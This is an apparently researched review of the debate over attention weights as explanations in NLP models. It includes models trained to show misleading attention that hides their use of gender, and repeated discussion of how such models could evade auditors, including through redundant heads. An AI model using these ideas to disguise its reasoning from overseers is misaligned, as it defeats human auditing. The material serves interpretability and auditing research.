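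One test used occupation biographies from De-Arteaga and colleagues, labeled as dentist, physician or surgeon. One explanation listed "D.D.S." and "teeth" as evidence for "dentist", while another listed "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence against it. Both led to the same average score of 71.2%. The crowdworkers who saw random highlights may have reached 75% in a similar way, since a review that misleads a classifier can also mislead a person.

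## The wider dispute over attention as explanation

Pruthi and colleagues trained their models to mislead, but most of the dispute over attention concerns models trained in the ordinary way. Jain and Wallace studied BiLSTMs trained this way on film reviews, news stories, hospital records and other texts. They compared the attention weights with other measures of each word's importance, then changed the weights to see whether the predictions changed too.

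### Comparing and changing a trained model's weights

Jain and Wallace compared attention with two other measures of word importance, gradient-based attribution and leave-one-out, which deletes one word at a time and records how far the output moves. They measured agreement between the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of words in the same order and 0 if they agree on half the pairs. On IMDb film reviews, τ between attention and gradients averaged 0.37, so the two agreed on just over two-thirds of word pairs. On posts about baseball and hockey, it was about 0.1.

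In a simpler model that does not mix information between words, τ rose to about 0.65 on IMDb and 0.81 on hospital records of anaemia patients. Jain and Wallace suspected that mixing had lowered τ in the BiLSTM. But part of the better agreement comes from how they computed gradients. They held the attention weights fixed, so a word's gradient score in the simpler model is its attention weight multiplied by a factor that depends on the word.

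A low correlation shows that two measures disagree, but not which one is wrong. Jain and Wallace accepted that gradients are not a ground truth, but pointed out that gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other much better than either did with attention. Later evidence weakens that argument. Neely and colleagues (2021), whose work Bibal and colleagues summarise, compared attention with LIME, integrated gradients and three other methods. They found only slight agreement between the methods and concluded that agreement is a poor test of an explanation.

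To see whether attention weights affected predictions, Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's weights 100 times. In one negative film review, where the word "waste" had a large weight, shuffling typically changed the output by only 0.006. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the prediction within 0.01 of the original. For the same review, they found weights that emphasised "was" instead of "waste" and left the prediction unchanged. Many texts in every dataset had such alternatives. The main exception was the records of patients with diabetes, where changing the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words in the record almost settle the diagnosis.

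Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed the most highly attended items in trained text classifiers. According to Bibal and colleagues, this reversed the model's decision less often than removing the items that gradients ranked highest. This finding is compatible with the deletion result in *Evaluating Explanations*, where removing highly attended words had a much larger effect than removing random ones, because attention can identify influential items better than chance but less well than gradients.

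The usual objection to Jain and Wallace's alternative weights is that no model produced them. Jain and Wallace separated the weights from the network that computes them and chose new ones for each text individually. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens and the output is a single number, so, unsurprisingly, many weightings lead to the same output. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that the model's own attention component might be unlikely to produce such weights. Pruthi and colleagues' models avoid this objection because the trained network itself computes the misleading weights for every text.

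### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter made this objection in *Attention is not not Explanation* and proposed four tests. They accepted the finding of weak correlations and focused on the alternative weights.

Their first test replaced the learned attention weights with equal ones and retrained the model. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of true cases a classifier finds with the share of its findings that are correct. On one news dataset, F1 was 0.964 with learned weights and 0.960 with equal ones. On the diabetes dataset the gap was larger, 0.775 against 0.706. They argued that changing the weights cannot reveal much about attention as an explanation where attention adds almost nothing to performance, so they dropped both news datasets.

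They then trained eight models that differed only in their random seeds, to see how much attention varies without manipulation. On short film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), the weights were fairly stable. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied a lot, which makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients less striking.

For the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained an adversary, a complete model that imitates an ordinary model's predictions while using different attention weights. For each text, training minimises

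L = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

Here a is the adversary and b is the ordinary base model. TVD is half the sum of the absolute differences between their predicted probabilities, and KL measures how far the adversary's attention weights are from the base model's. A larger λ rewards that distance more strongly.

On IMDb, one such adversary reached an F1 of 0.905, about the same as the base model. Its attention weights differed from the base model's by an average of 0.615, on a scale from 0 for identical weights to a maximum of 0.69. Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that their results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but found that manipulating it is much harder than Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search had suggested.

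The fourth test used attention weights from one model to guide another. The second model processed each word separately, with no information from neighbouring words, and had to combine the words using the supplied weights. The table gives its F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
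| Ordinary BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The ordinary BiLSTM's weights helped the simple model more than the weights it learned for itself, which is good evidence that ordinary training puts weight on useful words. The adversary's weights did worse than equal weights on SST and IMDb. On anaemia they worked as well as the ordinary ones, which Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute partly to a few highly predictive words in the records and partly to the adversary staying closer to the base model.

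Weights that score poorly in this test may still accurately describe which vectors the adversary used. The adversary is a BiLSTM, so its vector at an unimportant word can contain information from the rest of the review. The simple model receives only the word itself at that position, so the same weights can be useless to it.

### Why the auditing problem remains

Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary and the penalty of Pruthi and colleagues both produce misleading attention, but they shift the weights differently. Training moves the adversary's attention away from that of a base model, without singling out any words. The KL term grows fastest when the adversary puts weight on words that the base model almost ignores, so training shifts attention towards those words. The penalty requires only a list of words to avoid, and the remaining weight can go to any other words, including ones that a reader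 would expect to matter.

The guidance test could therefore expose some penalised models and miss others. In gender identification, a simple model guided by the manipulated BiLSTM's weights would get almost no information from the pronouns and would probably score poorly. In the occupation task, gender adds little to accuracy, so the same test might not detect the manipulation. Nobody seems to have run this comparison, though it would be easy with the published code.

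The comparison across random seeds is similarly limited, because an auditor could use it to spot unusual weights only by training ordinary versions of the model, which requires the developer's training data. Wiegreffe and Pinter's defence applies to attention that developed under ordinary training, and an auditor usually cannot tell from the finished model whether it was trained that way.

### How much depends on the task

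In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019), Vashishth and colleagues argued that whether attention explains a model's output depends on the task. Their main distinction, as Bibal and colleagues report it, is between tasks with one text and tasks with two. When a recurrent model classifies a single text, attention works much like a gate that controls how much of each word gets through, and the weights do not explain the model's reasoning. When the model must relate two texts, as in translation or in judging whether one sentence follows from another, changing the weights damages performance considerably. Vashishth and colleagues also found that the weights in these two-text tasks correlate with other measures of importance.

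Jain and Wallace's results support only part of this. Shuffling the weights had a large effect when their model answered questions about CNN news articles, a task that takes both a question and an article as input. But the correlation between attention and gradients on that task was only 0.20, lower than on the single-text IMDb task. Pruthi and colleagues' translation experiment also fits the claim about performance, since hiding the alignment lowered the score by several BLEU points. Their classification tasks each used a single text, the setting in which Vashishth and colleagues would expect attention to be least informative.

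### What the mathematics says

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, derived exact gradients for a transformer with one layer. With a single head, the gradient of the output with respect to token t's embedding is

∇ₜ f = αₜ [ Wᵥᵀwᵀ + (w(vₜ − v̄)/√d) Wₖᵀq ]

The matrix Wᵥ turns an embedding into a value vector vₜ, and Wₖ turns it into a key vector, which determines the score. The attention-weighted average of the value vectors is v̄. The final layer is w, the query of the CLS token is q, and the dimension of the keys is d. The first term in the brackets is the effect of changing the token's content while its weight stays the same. The second is the effect of changing its weight, which moves the other tokens' weights in the opposite direction.

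The attention weight multiplies everything in the formula, so some correlation between attention and gradients is expected in such a model. But attention is never negative, so it cannot show whether a word counted for or against a prediction. The final layer may also ignore a token's value vector, however much attention the token receives. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME give more insight than attention weights alone.

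The second term matters for hidden words. In the earlier example, training had lengthened the vector of "she" and cut its weight to 0.01, so the first term contributes only 0.01 to the gradient. If "medicine" adds nothing to the output and the scaling by √d is left out, the second term contributes about 1, because a small increase in the weight of such a long vector changes the output a lot. A gradient that includes both terms would therefore show that "she" matters, whereas one computed with fixed attention would show this only if multiplied by the vector. The formula holds for one layer, and Lopardo and colleagues warn that deeper networks may behave differently.

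In separate theoretical work, researchers have tried to make attention usable as an explanation by removing the part of the weights that doesn't affect the output. Brunner and colleagues (2020) showed in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that when a text has more tokens than a head's vectors have dimensions, infinitely many sets of weights can give the same output. For example, if three tokens have the values 0, 1 and 2, the weights 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give a weighted sum of 1, and so do 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4.

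Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, proposed a projection that maps all such equivalent sets to a single set, which they call efficient attention. In the example, both sets become one-third for each token. In tests with Wiegreffe and Pinter's model design, replacing attention with efficient attention left predictions almost unchanged. Naim and Asher also reported that ordinary and adversarial weights were nearly the same after projection, and took this as evidence that attention can explain predictions.

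There is a gap in their proof that efficient weights can never be negative and so form a proper probability distribution. With the same three values, the weights 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 become efficient weights of about 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15.

Efficient attention would not solve the auditing problem even without this gap. It guarantees a single answer only among sets of weights applied to the same vectors, but a manipulated model's vectors can change during training. In the example with "she" and "medicine", only one set of weights gives the output, so the projection would leave the misleading weight of 0.01 unchanged.

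### Combining weights with vectors

Kobayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed a more direct correction in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*: multiply each attention weight by the length of the vector it applies to. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, added direction, because two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel out. Their measure of how much token j contributes to the output oᵢ at position i is

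cᵢⱼ = αᵢⱼ × (‖vⱼ‖ / ‖oᵢ‖) × cos(oᵢ, vⱼ)

The vector vⱼ is the token's value after the head's output projection. The cosine is positive if the token pushes the output toward its final direction and negative if it pushes the output away from that direction. Within one head, the contributions add up to 1.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested the measure on four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Removing the tokens with the largest contributions harmed the models' predictions more than removing those with the largest attention weights or length-corrected weights. In Llama 3.1, attention alone explained 45% of the variation in contributions for tokens after the first. Adding length raised this to 58%, while adding direction instead raised it to 83%, so direction mattered more than the length that Kobayashi and colleagues had added.

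The first token was an extreme case. Language models often give it a very large share of attention, but attention explained only 8% of the variation in its contribution. Its vector is short and tends to point away from the other tokens' vectors. The vector still has a function, since the models' predictions got worse as Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank it towards zero.

Contribution weights measure how much each token contributes to an attention layer's output, which may differ from how much it contributes to the prediction. No measure that stops at the attention layer can correct for this difference. In the first worked example, "she performs surgery", the contributions are 0.62 for "she", 0.11 for "performs" and 0.27 for "surgery". The measure ranks "she" first, as attention does, although the final layer uses nothing that "she" adds to the sum.

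### Tests on large language models

Research in 2026 extended the dispute to language models that generate text. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) raised the pre-softmax attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in every layer and head. At the strongest setting, these tokens received 16% to 24% more attention. If attention to them helped a model keep track of context, performance should have improved.

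It did not improve significantly in GPT-2 or the 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model got worse, though that result comes from only two random seeds. In OPT-1.3B, small gains at short distances and small losses at longer ones roughly cancelled out. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the shift in attention only for tokens five positions apart, so the shift may have been weaker at longer distances. The intervention also pushed every head in the same direction, so its failure does not rule out that attention in particular heads matters.

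Their second argument is less convincing. They measured how quickly attention fades with distance and how well models recalled a fact among similar ones. At 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84.0% of trials and the smaller Llama in 58.5%. Dangal and Shakya say this is the opposite of what we would expect if fading attention impaired recall. But attention faded more in Llama (90%, against 82% in OPT), so the model that lost more attention also recalled less. The better evidence for their view is that both models recalled more at longer distances, even as attention fell, though the spacing between the facts also changed.

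Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, compared explanations with random selections of tokens. They kept the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranked highest, removed the rest and measured how much of the original prediction remained. They did the same with 50 random selections of equal size. The win rate is the share of random selections that the explanation beats, so an uninformative explanation should score about 50%.

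They tested seven language models on four English tasks. When they deleted the other tokens, attention fell below 50% in 4 of the 28 model-task combinations, and gradients did in 14. This conflicts with the earlier evidence that gradients identify important words better than attention, and makes gradients a doubtful standard for judging attention in these models. The models and tests differ too much from those of Serrano and Smith to say that either result is wrong.

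The method of removing tokens also affects the result. In a task that involved judging whether one sentence follows from another, attention in Llama 3.2 had a win rate of 86.4% when Basu and Chakraborty deleted the tokens, but 42.6% when they replaced them with words from other examples. For Qwen 2.5 on the same task, the win rate was about 77% with either method. Deletion leaves unnatural fragments, while replacement can introduce misleading words, so a result that holds under both deserves more trust. Both methods test only the most heavily weighted tokens, so neither shows what a model ignores.

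In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) describe a failed attempt to use attention maps to study how language models represent relations such as that between "Labradoodle" and "dog". By the middle layers, the vector at a word's position no longer closely resembled the word's original embedding. The maps also still looked linguistically meaningful after the researchers shuffled the embeddings or added noise to the attention scores, which is a good reason not to trust a map just because it looks sensible. But the paper gives no figures for these attention experiments, and a vector can change direction between layers while still carrying information about its word.

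Other researchers have moved from reading attention weights to intervening on whole attention heads. Kadem and Zheng trace this approach to work such as *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019), in which Michel and colleagues set the output of individual heads to zero and measured how much accuracy fell. Removing a single head made little difference for most of BERT's 144 heads, and the heads with the highest average attention weights were not necessarily the most important.

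Removing an attention head tests its effect directly, but the result can still be misleading. If two heads do the same job, removing either one may change nothing, while removing both causes a large drop in performance. Setting a head's output to zero can also give the rest of the network inputs unlike any it received in training, so some researchers replace the output with its average instead. Redundancy is the more serious problem for an auditor, because a model could pass a test of each head individually and still use gender through several of them.
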